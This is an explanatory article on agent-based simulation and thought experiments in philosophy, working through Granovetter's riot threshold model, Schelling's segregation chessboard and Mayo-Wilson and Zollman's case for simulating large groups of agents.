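# Computer Simulation and Thought Experiments as Ways to Study Large Groups of Sophisticated Agents

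## What thought experiments and simulations are

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone reasons through to support, refute or explore a claim. A simulation is a computer program that steps a model through time so that people can observe how the model behaves. Philosophers have relied on thought experiments since antiquity and on simulations for only a few decades. Some now use simulations where they would once have used thought experiments, especially for claims about whole societies.

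One of the oldest thought experiments comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who wanted to show that space is infinite. He imagined throwing a spear at the supposed edge of space. If the spear flies through, there was no edge. If it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge stopped it, and that thing is itself in space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), the example follows the usual pattern, in which we imagine a situation, let it run, see what happens and draw a conclusion. The example also shows how the method can fail, because Lucretius did not consider that space could be finite and have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length and no end.

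Thought experiments in moral and political philosophy are often about societies. Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, asks whether everyone could break promises when it suited them, and concludes that nobody in such a world would believe a promise, so promising would disappear. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, distinguish two reactions a reader may have to this. One is that a world without promises would be bad, which is a value judgement. The other is that promising would in fact die out, which is a claim about how a complicated social system behaves, and people can investigate it with evidence and mathematics. They also observe that Kant's reader has to imagine a world in which promising has already gone, skipping the process by which people stopped trusting one another.

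In a simulation, a computer calculates how a process unfolds. *Computer Simulations in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a narrow definition in which the program takes the state of a system (the values of all its variables) at time t, calculates the state at t + 1, uses that to calculate the state at t + 2, and so on. In physics, the steps usually come from equations that govern the whole system, as in a simulation of a severe storm. An agent-based model has no equations for the whole system. It represents each individual and its rules separately, and the group outcome follows from their interactions. A famous example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which individuals on a chessboard move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group.

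### A crowd of 100 people

The parts of an agent-based model are easiest to see in one small enough to run by hand. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes such a model, in which 100 people stand around in a square where a riot might start.

The people are the agents. Each has a state, rioting or not rioting, and a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot unprompted, and someone with a threshold of 99 joins only when everybody else has. The threshold sums up what the person stands to gain and lose, since the danger of arrest falls as the riot grows. An update rule determines an agent's next state from its present state and what it observes. Here, each agent joins at a given time step if the number of people rioting at the end of the last step is at least as large as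 its threshold. In Granovetter's basic version, people who join never leave. Parameters are the numbers the modeller sets before a run, here the size of the crowd and the list of thresholds. The recorded outcome is the number of rioters once nobody else joins.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts to riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one participant, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters and would see only one.

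A verbal description of the two crowds would be nearly the same. Both contain one hothead, some people who are easily led, a few who would hold out almost to the end, and many in between. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter calls them "essentially identical", and he imagines newspapers describing a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among respectable onlookers in the other. He was criticizing sociologists who infer a crowd's beliefs from its behaviour, but the example also matters for thought experiments. If a philosopher asks us to imagine a crowd whose members differ in their readiness to riot, the description fits both of these crowds, even though they end in opposite ways.

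A gap placed by hand might look like a trick, so Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. The people rioting at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the present riot satisfies, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing at the first level r for which F(r) = r. Granovetter fixed the average threshold at 25 and varied only the spread around it. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. Just past that point it jumps to nearly 100. The algebra explains the jump: below the critical spread the riot gets stuck at a low solution of F(r) = r, and above it that low solution no longer exists. Granovetter admitted that he had no obvious sociological explanation to put beside the mathematical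 one.

The outcome can still be worked out by hand after adding the simplest random element, which is who happens to turn up. Suppose a city's people have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and each crowd is a random draw of 100 of them. By Granovetter's arithmetic, there is a 37 per cent chance that the crowd contains no instigator, and a further 14 per cent chance that it contains one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent. About half of all gatherings therefore end with one rioter or none, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd from the same city would riot.

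When Granovetter let friends count for more than strangers, he could no longer work out the results by hand. Even a moderate number of people can be friends in an almost limitless number of patterns, and repeated attempts to derive the distribution of outcomes by algebra failed. His co-worker Douglas Danforth wrote simulations instead. The computer fixed the parameters, constructed one friendship network after another, ran the model on each until the crowd settled, and recorded the number of rioters. A model with random elements needs repeated runs because one run shows only one of the possible outcomes. The runs revealed a difference between the two crowds that doesn't appear in the hand calculation. The crowd with the gap kept its small riot, which rarely grew beyond five to ten people. In the other crowd, almost any pattern of friendship could break the full riot of 100, and under most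 of the settings tried the most common result was a single rioter.

### Checking a model

Verification means checking that the program does what the modeller intended. If a programmer typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" in the crowd's update rule, the instigator would wait for somebody else to begin, and no crowd would ever riot. Published models have had errors this small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020), critics of Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's 2009 model of scientific research found the opposite error in its code, which made some of the simulated scientists move back and forth between two positions of equal value, often both worthless.

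Validation means checking the model's assumptions or outputs against the world. For the crowd, that would involve measuring people's thresholds or comparing the predicted riots with real ones. Granovetter's original article contains no such test, so it shows that nearly identical crowds *can* behave in opposite ways, but not how often real ones do.

Robustness is the degree to which a result survives changes in the model's assumptions and parameters. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested Granovetter's model in this respect. His agents never make a mistake: each joins at exactly its threshold and not a moment sooner. Macy and Evtushenko gave each agent a probability of rioting instead,

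p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the agent's threshold, L is the percentage of the crowd already rioting, and m sets how sharply the agent switches from staying out to joining in. They also let rioters drop out. In the milder of their two main settings, agents departed from the strict rule about 3 per cent of the time on average. One would expect more erratic people to make a more erratic crowd. In fact most of the unpredictability vanished, since someone who joins by mistake can carry the riot across a gap in the thresholds. The knife-edge between one rioter and 100 thus depends heavily on an assumption that nobody would defend as a description of people. Granovetter's broader point, that a collective outcome need not reflect what the individuals prefer, does not depend on it, and Macy and Evtushenko accept it.

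### The prisoner's dilemma and sophisticated agents

Many of the simulations that moral philosophers use start from a game. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-person game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. A common set of payoffs, in points, is this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
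| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so two players who reason like this get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Modellers also require the reward for joint cooperation to exceed the average of 5 and 0, so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other. Philosophers value the game because it lets them use calculation to study Hobbes's problem of how a society of egoists could come to cooperate.

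Social scientists have extended the game to large groups by treating each person as playing against all the others taken together. The psychologist Roger Brown analysed the stampede from a burning theatre this way in 1965. Granovetter objected that this works only if everyone has the same preferences. He also objected that game theory typically has all the players decide simultaneously, whereas people in a riot watch what others do and then act. In an agent-based model, agents can have different preferences and act in sequence.

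The members of Granovetter's crowd still only follow a fixed rule, whereas a sophisticated agent learns, forms expectations about others, or reasons about how others will respond to it. Learning is the smallest change from a fixed rule. An agent that learns changes its rule in response to results, for instance by copying whichever neighbour earned the most points in the last round of prisoner's dilemmas. An agent with expectations acts on what it thinks others are about to do. The crowd members in Richard Berk's 1974 analysis of a riot, which Granovetter discusses, act once enough of them expect the others to act too.

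An agent that reasons about responses also considers how other people will react to its own move, and this can overturn a result. The crowd that stopped at one rioter contains two people with a threshold of 2. One of them may realize that if he joined now, there would be two rioters, which would bring in the other, and the rest would then follow in order. If he decides to risk being nearly alone for a moment, the riot grows to 100 although nobody's threshold has changed. If both of them work this out, each may prefer that the other go first, and the outcome then depends on what each believes about the other's beliefs.

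Modellers found this last ability hard to build. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes agents that follow simple decision rules, agents that maximise a utility function (a numerical score of how much they want each outcome) and agents that learn by trial and error. It also reproduces Kathleen Carley and Allen Newell's list of the capabilities a simulated social agent needs, which runs from perception and memory to asking questions and giving commands. Carley and Newell had achieved everything on the list except social analysis, their term for the agent's models of other agents and of the organisation around it.

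### How simulation entered philosophy

Social scientists began using computers well before philosophers did. According to Holme and Tsvetkova, the first doctoral thesis in social science based on computer simulations appeared only about five years after the ENIAC, the first programmable computer, began operating after the Second World War. In 1971 Schelling and the psychologist James Sakoda each published a checkerboard model of how groups form, and Granovetter later adapted his thresholds from Schelling's. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the early 1980s. Among philosophers, Peter Danielson programmed players with different moral rules for *Artificial Morality* (1992), Brian Skyrms applied evolutionary models to the social contract in the 1990s, and Patrick Grim, Gary Mar and Paul St. Denis published *The Philosophical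 Computer* in 1998. Grim (2019) suggested in *Editorial introduction to the Topical Issue “Computer Modeling in Philosophy”* that computational modelling would play the part in twenty-first-century philosophy that logic had played in the twentieth.

Philosophers in general have been more reserved. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman found only one article that discusses simulation in five recent handbooks of philosophical method, and they report that colleagues regularly ask them why their research counts as philosophy. They want simulation to be a core method, alongside thought experiments and logic, though they grant that no simulation can show whether abortion is moral. That leaves open when simulating a scenario is better than imagining it in a thought experiment. The question is most pressing for large groups whose members learn from, predict and react to one another, and for moral principles that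 have unforeseen effects once everybody acts on them.

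## The argument that large groups should be simulated and not only imagined

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman defend simulation by comparing it with a method that philosophers already use. They assume that thought experiments are a legitimate part of philosophy, list what philosophers do with them, and argue that a simulation often does the same work better when the subject is a society. In steps, the argument runs:

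1. Philosophers legitimately use thought experiments, and they do so for at least six purposes.
2. Several of these purposes often require working out how many people would act and react over time.
3. A thought experiment tends to succeed when the imagined scene is easy to remember, check and alter, and when it draws on knowledge that the thinker has but can't put into words.
4. Imagined societies mostly lack these advantages.
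5. Simulated societies keep many of them, and a computer can also keep track of numbers of people and chance events that nobody could follow in the head.
6. If a method serves a philosophical purpose better than an accepted method does, some philosophers should use it.

It follows that some philosophers should use simulations to study how societies behave. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman call simulation a "core" method, but they claim only that it is sometimes more effective than a thought experiment. They don't think every philosopher should build models. They also argue that writing a program trains philosophers to notice hidden assumptions, which would be a benefit even if nobody else saw the program.

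### Six uses of thought experiments

The most familiar use is to elicit normative intuitions, which are judgements about what is right or good that a person has not consciously inferred from something else. In an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake to find your body connected to a violinist who will die unless she stays connected for nine months. Many readers judge that you may disconnect her. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman claim no advantage for simulation here. They do claim one for the other five uses:

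- Philosophers justify counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. Kant's claim about promises is one. C. A. J. Coady imagined Martians whose statements about absent objects turn out to be false whenever anyone checks. He concluded that we would have no reason to think the Martians were reporting anything at all, and so that most of what people report must be true.
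- They test whether one claim follows from another. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't seem to know it. Edmund Gettier used cases of this kind in 1963 to show that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.
- They separate the factors that might explain something. Arthur Danto imagined a gallery of identical red canvases, some of them art and some not, to show that appearance alone cannot explain what makes an object art.
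- They show that something is possible. Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and admitted that the man might be able to picture the missing shade. If so, not every simple idea comes from experience.
- They explore how a system changes over time. Robert Nozick imagined an equal society whose members each choose to pay a little to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain becomes rich and the equality disappears, although nobody has done anything wrong.

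One example can have several uses. Philosophers also use Thomson's violinist to argue that even if a fetus is an innocent person, it doesn't follow that abortion is wrong.

The simulations that Mayo-Wilson and Zollman offer as comparisons come from outside philosophy or from its borders. In 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked polio researchers what would have happened in Tajikistan's 2010 outbreak if the vaccination campaign had covered children of more ages. Three groups built simulations to answer this counterfactual question. One found that the wider campaign would have made almost no difference, which most people would not expect.

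They cite Rule 110 to show that very simple parts can form a very complicated whole. It is a row of cells, each on or off, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a list of eight instructions describes the entire rule. A long enough row can nevertheless carry out any computation that a computer program can. Their last example, Schelling's chessboard model, illustrates a possible cause of segregation. Individuals who move only when fewer than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group end up, on average, with three-quarters of their neighbours from that group.

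Normative intuitions are different because they don't depend on calculating anything. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, observes that thought experiments in science are mostly used to work out what would happen, whereas those in ethics are very often used to work out how we should evaluate it. In the best-known trolley case, a driver must either let a runaway trolley kill five workers or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. The description already states the consequences of each choice, so a simulation would add nothing. Nozick's example raises both kinds of question. A simulation could calculate how fast incomes diverge as more people buy tickets, but it couldn't settle whether the state may tax Chamberlain to restore equality. The case for simulation therefore applies only to ethical judgements that depend on consequences nobody has stipulated.

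### Whether thought experiments tell us about real cases

Some philosophers doubt the starting assumption that thought experiments are a sound method in ethics. In science, an experiment has internal validity if its result comes from the factor that the experimenter varied, and external validity if the result also holds outside the experiment. Walsh (2026), in *Internal Validity, External Validity and the Evaluation of Thought Experiments*, discusses James Wilson's and Dowding's criticism that moral philosophers have paid too little attention to both kinds of validity.

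The ticking-bomb case shows the difficulty with external validity. A terrorist has hidden a bomb that will kill thousands, and we know that only torture will get her to reveal how to defuse it. A reader may accept that torture is permissible in this case and still learn little about real interrogations, in which nobody has such knowledge. Internal validity can fail too, because people may be responding to something other than the reason they would give. Brun cites research in which skin colour influenced judgements about trolley cases, even among people strongly committed to the view that skin colour is morally irrelevant.

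In *Thought Experiments, Experience, and Ethical Insight*, Wilson argues that literature gives ethical insight because it creates rich worlds of experience, and that thought experiments typically lack this richness. He therefore rejects one possible defence of thought experiments, that readers learn from them in the way they learn from novels.

If these critics are right, the fact that philosophers already accept thought experiments is a weak reason for accepting simulations. But we can still ask which method does a given job better. Simulation has a clear advantage in internal validity. A modeller can run a promise-keeping society many times, changing only how long people remember a broken promise, and any difference beyond what chance would produce must come from that change. A reader who tries to imagine a more forgetful society can't be sure that nothing else has changed. Running a model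 on a computer doesn't by itself improve external validity, since the model still has to resemble real societies in the respects that matter to the question.

### Why imagination works for simple physical systems

Galileo asked his readers to imagine a perfectly smooth ball on a frictionless surface that extends all the way round the Earth, and claimed that the ball would keep circling. Most readers can follow him without knowing any equations of motion. The physicist Ernst Mach offered an explanation in 1883, writing that people absorb far more from their experience of nature than they put into words, and that a thought experiment lets them draw on this knowledge. Anyone who has watched things roll has some of the knowledge that Galileo's example requires.

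Tamar Szabó Gendler developed Mach's idea in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998). She discusses another of Galileo's examples, this one against the theory that heavier bodies fall faster. If we tie a light stone to a heavy one, the theory implies both that the light stone should slow the heavy one and that the pair, being heavier, should fall faster than the heavy stone alone. Gendler argues that reasoning about particular imagined objects, such as these stones, can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. In her account, people often reason with images, which uses different mental processes from deducing one sentence from another.

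Mayo-Wilson and Zollman use a geometrical example to identify what makes some images helpful. Suppose someone wants to show that one can draw a square with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Written instructions would be hard to follow, whereas a series of drawings is easy to remember. The drawings are also surveyable, meaning that a reader can look them over and check that each step uses only the permitted tools. And they are manipulable, because the reader can mentally tilt the first line, see that the construction still works, and so learn that the line's angle doesn't matter. Galileo's ball has the same three features. A reader can imagine it larger, or made of wood instead of bronze, and it still rolls.

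The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that images have no such special power. In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), he claims that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, so whatever they teach us about the world must come from their premises, stated or unstated, by deductive or inductive reasoning. One of his reasons is that he has found no thought experiment in science that he couldn't rewrite as an argument. Another is that thought experiments can go wrong, and some even come in pairs with opposite results, such as one meant to show that the world is infinite and another meant to show that it is finite. If we can still use them reliably, something in the thought experiment itself must let us tell good ones from bad ones, and Norton thinks this can only be the form of a good argument.

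Norton illustrates the point with a puzzle from special relativity, in which moving objects contract in their direction of motion. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, so that the rod exactly fits the slot it leaves, and then sends it towards the slot at an angle. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and passes through. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod cannot pass. Only one of these can be true, and a reader might conclude that the contraction isn't real. He writes the reasoning out as numbered premises and finds a false one, that a rod and slot parallel when seen from the plate are also parallel when seen from the rod. Seen from the rod, they are at an angle to each other, which allows the rod to pass through the shorter slot.

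Norton's view remains contested. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never gives a thought experiment any deep justification. Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, finds a serious tension between this view and Norton's theory of induction, which holds that facts about a particular subject, not a universal logical form, justify an inductive inference. Stuart recommends a more pluralist account of how thought experiments produce knowledge.

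The argument for simulation doesn't depend on who is right in this debate. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman grant Mach's and Gendler's conclusions but argue that they don't extend to societies. Their case is probably stronger if Norton is right, because a thought experiment about a society would then be an argument with many unstated premises and more steps than anyone can carry out mentally. Writing a program requires stating the premises, and a computer carries out the steps. In 2012, Norton and Claus Beisbart argued that simulations are more like arguments than like traditional scientific experiments.

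### Why imagination is less reliable for societies

Galileo's thought experiment involves one ball and one surface, while Kant's involves a whole population. Even 100 people form 4,950 pairs. If each pair may or may not be friends, there are 2^4950 possible patterns of friendship, a number with nearly 1,500 digits. No mental picture can represent all of these, yet the pattern can affect how far a riot spreads, as it did in Granovetter's simulations. Kant's readers also have to consider what everyone believes, wants and intends, which is more than the shape, weight and speed that matter for a ball.

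Chance also makes large groups hard to imagine accurately. A simple mechanical system does more or less the same thing each time, but most social systems have a range of possible outcomes with different probabilities. Someone who imagines a crowd usually pictures one crowd with one ending, and so would miss how often Granovetter's randomly drawn crowds failed to riot.

It is also hard to picture how a society changes. A diagram can show a ball's path, but the rules by which trust spreads or collapses usually have no geometrical form. Sophisticated agents make this harder. To work out whether Anna will keep a promise to Ben, a reader may need to know how she expects him to react if she breaks it, and his reaction may depend on what he thinks she expected.

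The last difficulty is that the store of experience Mach described may be a poor guide to other societies. Physical laws are the same everywhere, so a lifetime of watching objects move in one town is a fair guide to how they move elsewhere, but norms differ from place to place and from century to century. We also have fewer chances to correct mistakes about societies. According to Buzzoni (2017), in *Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach on Thought Experiments*, Mach held that thought experiments always remain subject to the authority of real ones. A child who expects a dropped cup to float finds out immediately that she was wrong, but nobody has been able to check their expectations about a world without promises by observing one.

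### Which advantages a simulation keeps

Simulations, like thought experiments, leave some things out and distort others to focus attention on what is being studied. Galileo ignored friction so that his readers could concentrate on motion, and a modeller might ignore everything about people except their beliefs and their record of keeping promises. A modeller can also manipulate a simulation, for example by changing the size of the group and running the program again to see whether the result changes.

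Simulations can also show what nobody could picture unaided, such as clusters forming among thousands of agents drawn as coloured dots. But this preserves only part of what made the drawings of the square useful. A reader can check every step of the reasoning in those drawings, while someone watching the dots sees only the result. The simulated society is easier to look at than the imagined one, but it is not surveyable in the same sense, and this is the weakest part of the claim that simulations share the virtues of thought experiments.

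One advantage of a simulation over any thought experiment is that modellers have to write their beliefs about how people behave into the program as explicit rules. Once the program is public, other people can criticise the rules, change them and see what happens.

### Social knowledge, clouds and the modeller's intuitions

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman claim that people often lack reliable knowledge of social dynamics, or can't tell such knowledge from prejudice. An obvious objection is that people know a great deal about social life. They predict how their colleagues will react to bad news, and they queue, bargain and gossip without running simulations. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman don't deny that people sometimes get social questions right. They discuss Elliott Wagner's model of communication between humans and hostile aliens, and they expect most readers to predict its outcome correctly when the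 language has two words. With three words, the system becomes chaotic, and their own intuition failed.

The claim that imagination alone is a poor way to predict how groups behave is convincing for societies very unlike our own, such as Hobbes's state of nature, but less so for small and familiar groups. It is also an empirical claim, and the argument for it relies on general reasons and a few striking models, not on measurements of how often people's predictions fail. Psychologists could test it by asking people to predict the behaviour of groups of increasing size and comparing their answers with what the groups do.

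An anonymous referee of the paper also objected that complex physical systems defeat the imagination too. Nobody can work out in their head how a cloud will develop. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman agree and take this as further support for simulation, since no scientist today would try to predict clouds without a computer. The reply works, but it makes the need for simulation depend on how many parts interact and how, not on whether the parts are people. A quarrel between two friends may therefore be a better subject for imagination than a thunderstorm. The cloud example shows that imagination is inadequate for complex systems, but it doesn't show that social simulations are as trustworthy as weather forecasts. Meteorologists have well-tested equations for air and water, and nobody has equations of that quality for people who make and break promises.

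A more serious objection is that if our intuitions about society are unreliable, and modellers choose their rules by intuition, simulation seems no better than a thought experiment. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman answer that anyone who imagines how a society would develop already relies on a model, but one whose assumptions are hidden. Writing the assumptions down at least allows others to find the bad ones. The history of Granovetter's riot model supports this answer. Macy and Evtushenko replaced his rule to see how much the results depended on it, and they could do this only because he had stated his rule exactly.

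A second answer is that a simulation needs intuitions only about individuals. Most of us have seen individuals hesitate and then follow others, so we have some basis for judging that people are readier to join a riot when many others have joined. A simulation can then calculate how a crowd of 100 such people will end up, whereas someone who relies on imagination has to judge that too.

Neither answer removes the objection completely. An explicit rule can still be false, and if a whole community of modellers shares a mistaken idea of how people learn, its models may agree with one another and all be wrong. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman acknowledge this danger, and also warn that modellers sometimes adopt an implausible assumption simply because their programming language makes it easy to implement.

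### Mathematics, history and laboratory studies

Even if simulation is better than imagination, it might still be worse than its most direct competitor, mathematics. When a proof is available, it is usually preferable because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a simulation covers only the cases that someone ran. Granovetter's riot model, for example, was simulated on a computer only after algebra had failed.

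Simulation and proof often work in sequence. In 1996 Brian Skyrms used simulations to show that agents who start without a shared language can come to communicate under the replicator dynamics, an equation in which strategies that do better than average become more common. Simon Huttegger proved a more general result in 2007. Skyrms discussed simulations of agents who learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever has worked for them before, in 2006, and Argiento and colleagues gave a proof in 2009. Simulation can suggest what is worth proving, and researchers can still use it where nobody has found a proof.

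Historical and laboratory evidence has an advantage over mathematics and simulation because it comes from real people. But historians can study only societies that have existed, and experimenters cannot ethically persuade a whole town to stop keeping its promises. The polio study combined history with simulation. The researchers fitted their models' parameters to the actual outbreak, then changed only the ages of the vaccinated children. Philosophers seldom have such good data for the societies they imagine.

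The argument doesn't show that simulation is better than any of these alternatives, and Mayo-Wilson and Zollman don't claim that it is. They recommend using several methods together, in part because thought experiments and simulations go wrong in different ways. If both give the same answer, a philosopher has more reason to believe it than if only one had been tried, provided the modeller didn't choose the rules to reproduce the thought experiment's answer.

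### Whether simulation is philosophy

Some critics accept that simulation is a good method but say that it isn't a philosophical one. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman reply that if this means philosophers have rarely used simulations, it is true but doesn't settle whether they should use them in future. The objection could also mean that philosophers ought not to use simulations, but then, they say, it assumes the point in dispute. Only someone who defines philosophy by its methods could rule simulation out in advance, and that definition would also exclude much work that everyone calls philosophy.

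A more practical version of the complaint is that philosophers should leave modelling to scientists. Ethicists who write about climate change need to understand climate models, but nobody expects them to build one. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman respond that scientists aren't working on some questions that interest philosophers. They add that philosophers often need to modify an existing model to fit their own question, and that if no philosophers could program, the profession couldn't judge the models it relied on. This shows that philosophy needs some people who can build models, but not how many, or that they must work in philosophy departments rather than collaborate with people in other fields.

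In 2020, the philosophy news site Daily Nous invited discussion of the paper in *Computer Simulation as “Core Philosophical Method”*, and most of the philosophers who commented were sympathetic. Martin Peterson said he and a colleague had already used simulations to study the argument from disagreement in metaethics. Branden Fitelson agreed with the paper but wanted philosophers to remember other computational methods, such as automated theorem proving. David Chalmers pointed out that PhilPapers, the online index of philosophical research, has a category for computational philosophy. Zollman replied that large parts of the profession still regard simulation as unorthodox.

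The one hostile comment concerned Rule 110. Its writer recalled logicians at Indiana being bored when a visiting speaker presented a simple system that can perform any computation as though it were a great discovery. Logicians had known of such systems since the 1930s. The complaint is fair, because a philosopher can learn from a Turing machine, with pencil and paper, that simple parts can produce complicated behaviour. But it applies to only one of the three examples, the one least related to societies.

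Mayo-Wilson and Zollman end with a thought experiment of their own, which they think no social simulation could replace. In some future century, philosophers have computers implanted in their brains and can run social simulations without effort, sometimes without being aware of it. When such a philosopher considers what would happen if everybody broke promises, a simulation produces the answer that comes to mind. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman think this would count as philosophy, and they see no reason why the same simulation should count for less when it runs on a machine outside the brain.

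The example is effective against anyone who objects to a calculation merely because a machine does it, since where a calculation takes place seems irrelevant to its value. It is less effective against a critic who thinks philosophers should be able to give reasons for their conclusions. That critic could say that a philosopher whose implant supplies an answer without the steps is as unable to justify it as one who reads it off a screen. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman would reply that the same is true of ordinary intuitions, because people often judge an act to be wrong without being able to explain why.

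## How individual rules produce group results nobody intended

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's claim that people are bad at predicting what groups will do depends heavily on three models with very simple rules. The models cover people choosing where to live, enemies who talk to each other, and a row of cells with no people in it. Intuition fails for a different reason in each model, and a computer can help in a different way.

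### Schelling's chessboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) moved counters around a grid by hand, without a computer. He told readers they could check his results in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper. The counters represent people from two groups, and a person's neighbours are whoever occupies the eight surrounding squares. Under the one-third rule, people move if fewer than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. They go to the nearest empty square where at least a third would, without trying to predict what anyone else will do.

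Here is a small invented example, with six As, six Bs and four empty squares:

```
Start          End
A B B .        B B . A
B A . A        B . A A
B B A A        B B A A
. B A .        . B A .
```

At the start, only the A in the second row and second column wants to move. Two of that person's seven neighbours are As, which is less than a third. One square to the right, three of six neighbours would be As, so the person moves there.

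The A in the top left corner was content with one A among three neighbours, but that A has just left. In the nearest empty square, only two of seven neighbours would be As, so this person moves to the top right corner, where two of three are. The B beside that corner is now unhappy, because the newcomer has reduced the share of Bs among that person's neighbours from one in three to one in four. The B moves to the empty top left corner, and everyone is content.

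Three people moved, and two of them had been satisfied at the start. If we count every person's neighbours and add up the totals, 28 out of 52 (54 per cent) belonged to that person's own group at the start, and 36 out of 48 (75 per cent) did at the end. The groups now occupy separate halves of the board, although everyone would have accepted a neighbourhood in which two-thirds of the people belonged to the other group. The only two events in the model are someone wanting to leave and someone arriving, but each causes more of the other, which makes the result hard to predict by intuition.

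The board above was arranged to keep the chain short, so its figures don't show what usually happens. The average of three-quarters that Mayo-Wilson and Zollman report comes from a larger run. NetLogo, a programming language for agent-based models, includes a version in which people who want 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70 per cent on average.

Schelling's own result at one-third was much weaker. He found only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, or under 60 per cent. He found strong segregation when people wanted at least half their neighbours to be like themselves. On a board of 208 squares with 138 people, about half of each person's neighbours were like them at the start. After everyone had settled, the figure was over 80 per cent or about 90 per cent, depending on the order in which he moved people. A likely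 reason for the difference at one-third is how people move. Schelling sent them to the nearest acceptable square, where they might have only just enough neighbours of their own kind, whereas computer versions often move people at random until they land somewhere acceptable.

Schelling gave three reasons why segregation rises so steeply as the share of like neighbours people demand goes from about 35 to 50 per cent. More people are unhappy at the start. Each of them has to find more neighbours of the same kind, and so becomes a like neighbour to more people. Each move also upsets more of those who had been content. A reader might foresee any one of these effects, but it is hard to judge their combined size when they multiply one another.

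Schelling also found a case in which a restriction helped the people it restricted. Suppose a small minority is scattered at random along a line, and each member wants half of the eight nearest neighbours to be of the same group. If they can travel any distance, they all move to the few places where enough of their group already live. If they can't travel that far, Schelling let them settle for the nearest place with three like neighbours out of eight. Others then join them there, and everyone ends up with at least half after a shorter journey. Sophisticated agents could manage this without the restriction, because someone who expected others to follow would stop at a place with three like neighbours.

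### People who want to be in the minority

*Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg, 2012) tests a preference for being in the minority, because it may not seem very surprising that people who want some neighbours of their own kind end up with a lot of them. The model's 498 agents are divided equally into three types and live on a 35-by-35 grid whose edges join up, so that nobody lives at the edge. All agents can see the same distance, and each is content only if its own type makes up less than a third of the agents in view. Otherwise it walks up to ten squares in a random direction and tries again.

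When agents could see fewer than five squares, small clusters kept forming and dissolving, and the model did not reliably settle. When they could see between five squares and nearly the whole grid, it always settled, usually with the types in separate clusters. The clusters were largest, at about 33 agents, when agents could see about 16 squares. When everyone could see the entire grid, each type made up exactly a third of the view, so no agent could be content.

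Clusters can form because an agent's immediate neighbourhood is only a small part of what it can see. An agent with a view of eight squares sees 197 squares, and only 49 of them are within four squares of it. Its own type could fill all 49 and still be a minority in the wider area. Neighbouring agents also see almost the same area, so a spot that suits one agent probably suits others of its type, and they gather there. Still, except at the extremes of vision, about a quarter of the settled runs showed no real segregation.

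These models show that segregation *can* arise among people who don't want it, so you can't tell from a map of a segregated city what its residents want. In another of Schelling's versions, people wanted three neighbours of their own kind and were indifferent to everyone else. The board ended up just over 75 per cent alike, much as it had when people insisted on not being outnumbered. Muldoon and colleagues' agents formed clusters even though they were looking for the opposite.

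But this also makes the model a poor guide to causes. If many motives lead to the same pattern, we can't tell from the pattern alone which motive produced it in Chicago. Muldoon and colleagues point out that a fragile result would be more informative, because if segregation appeared only under narrow and realistic conditions, finding it would be some evidence that those conditions held.

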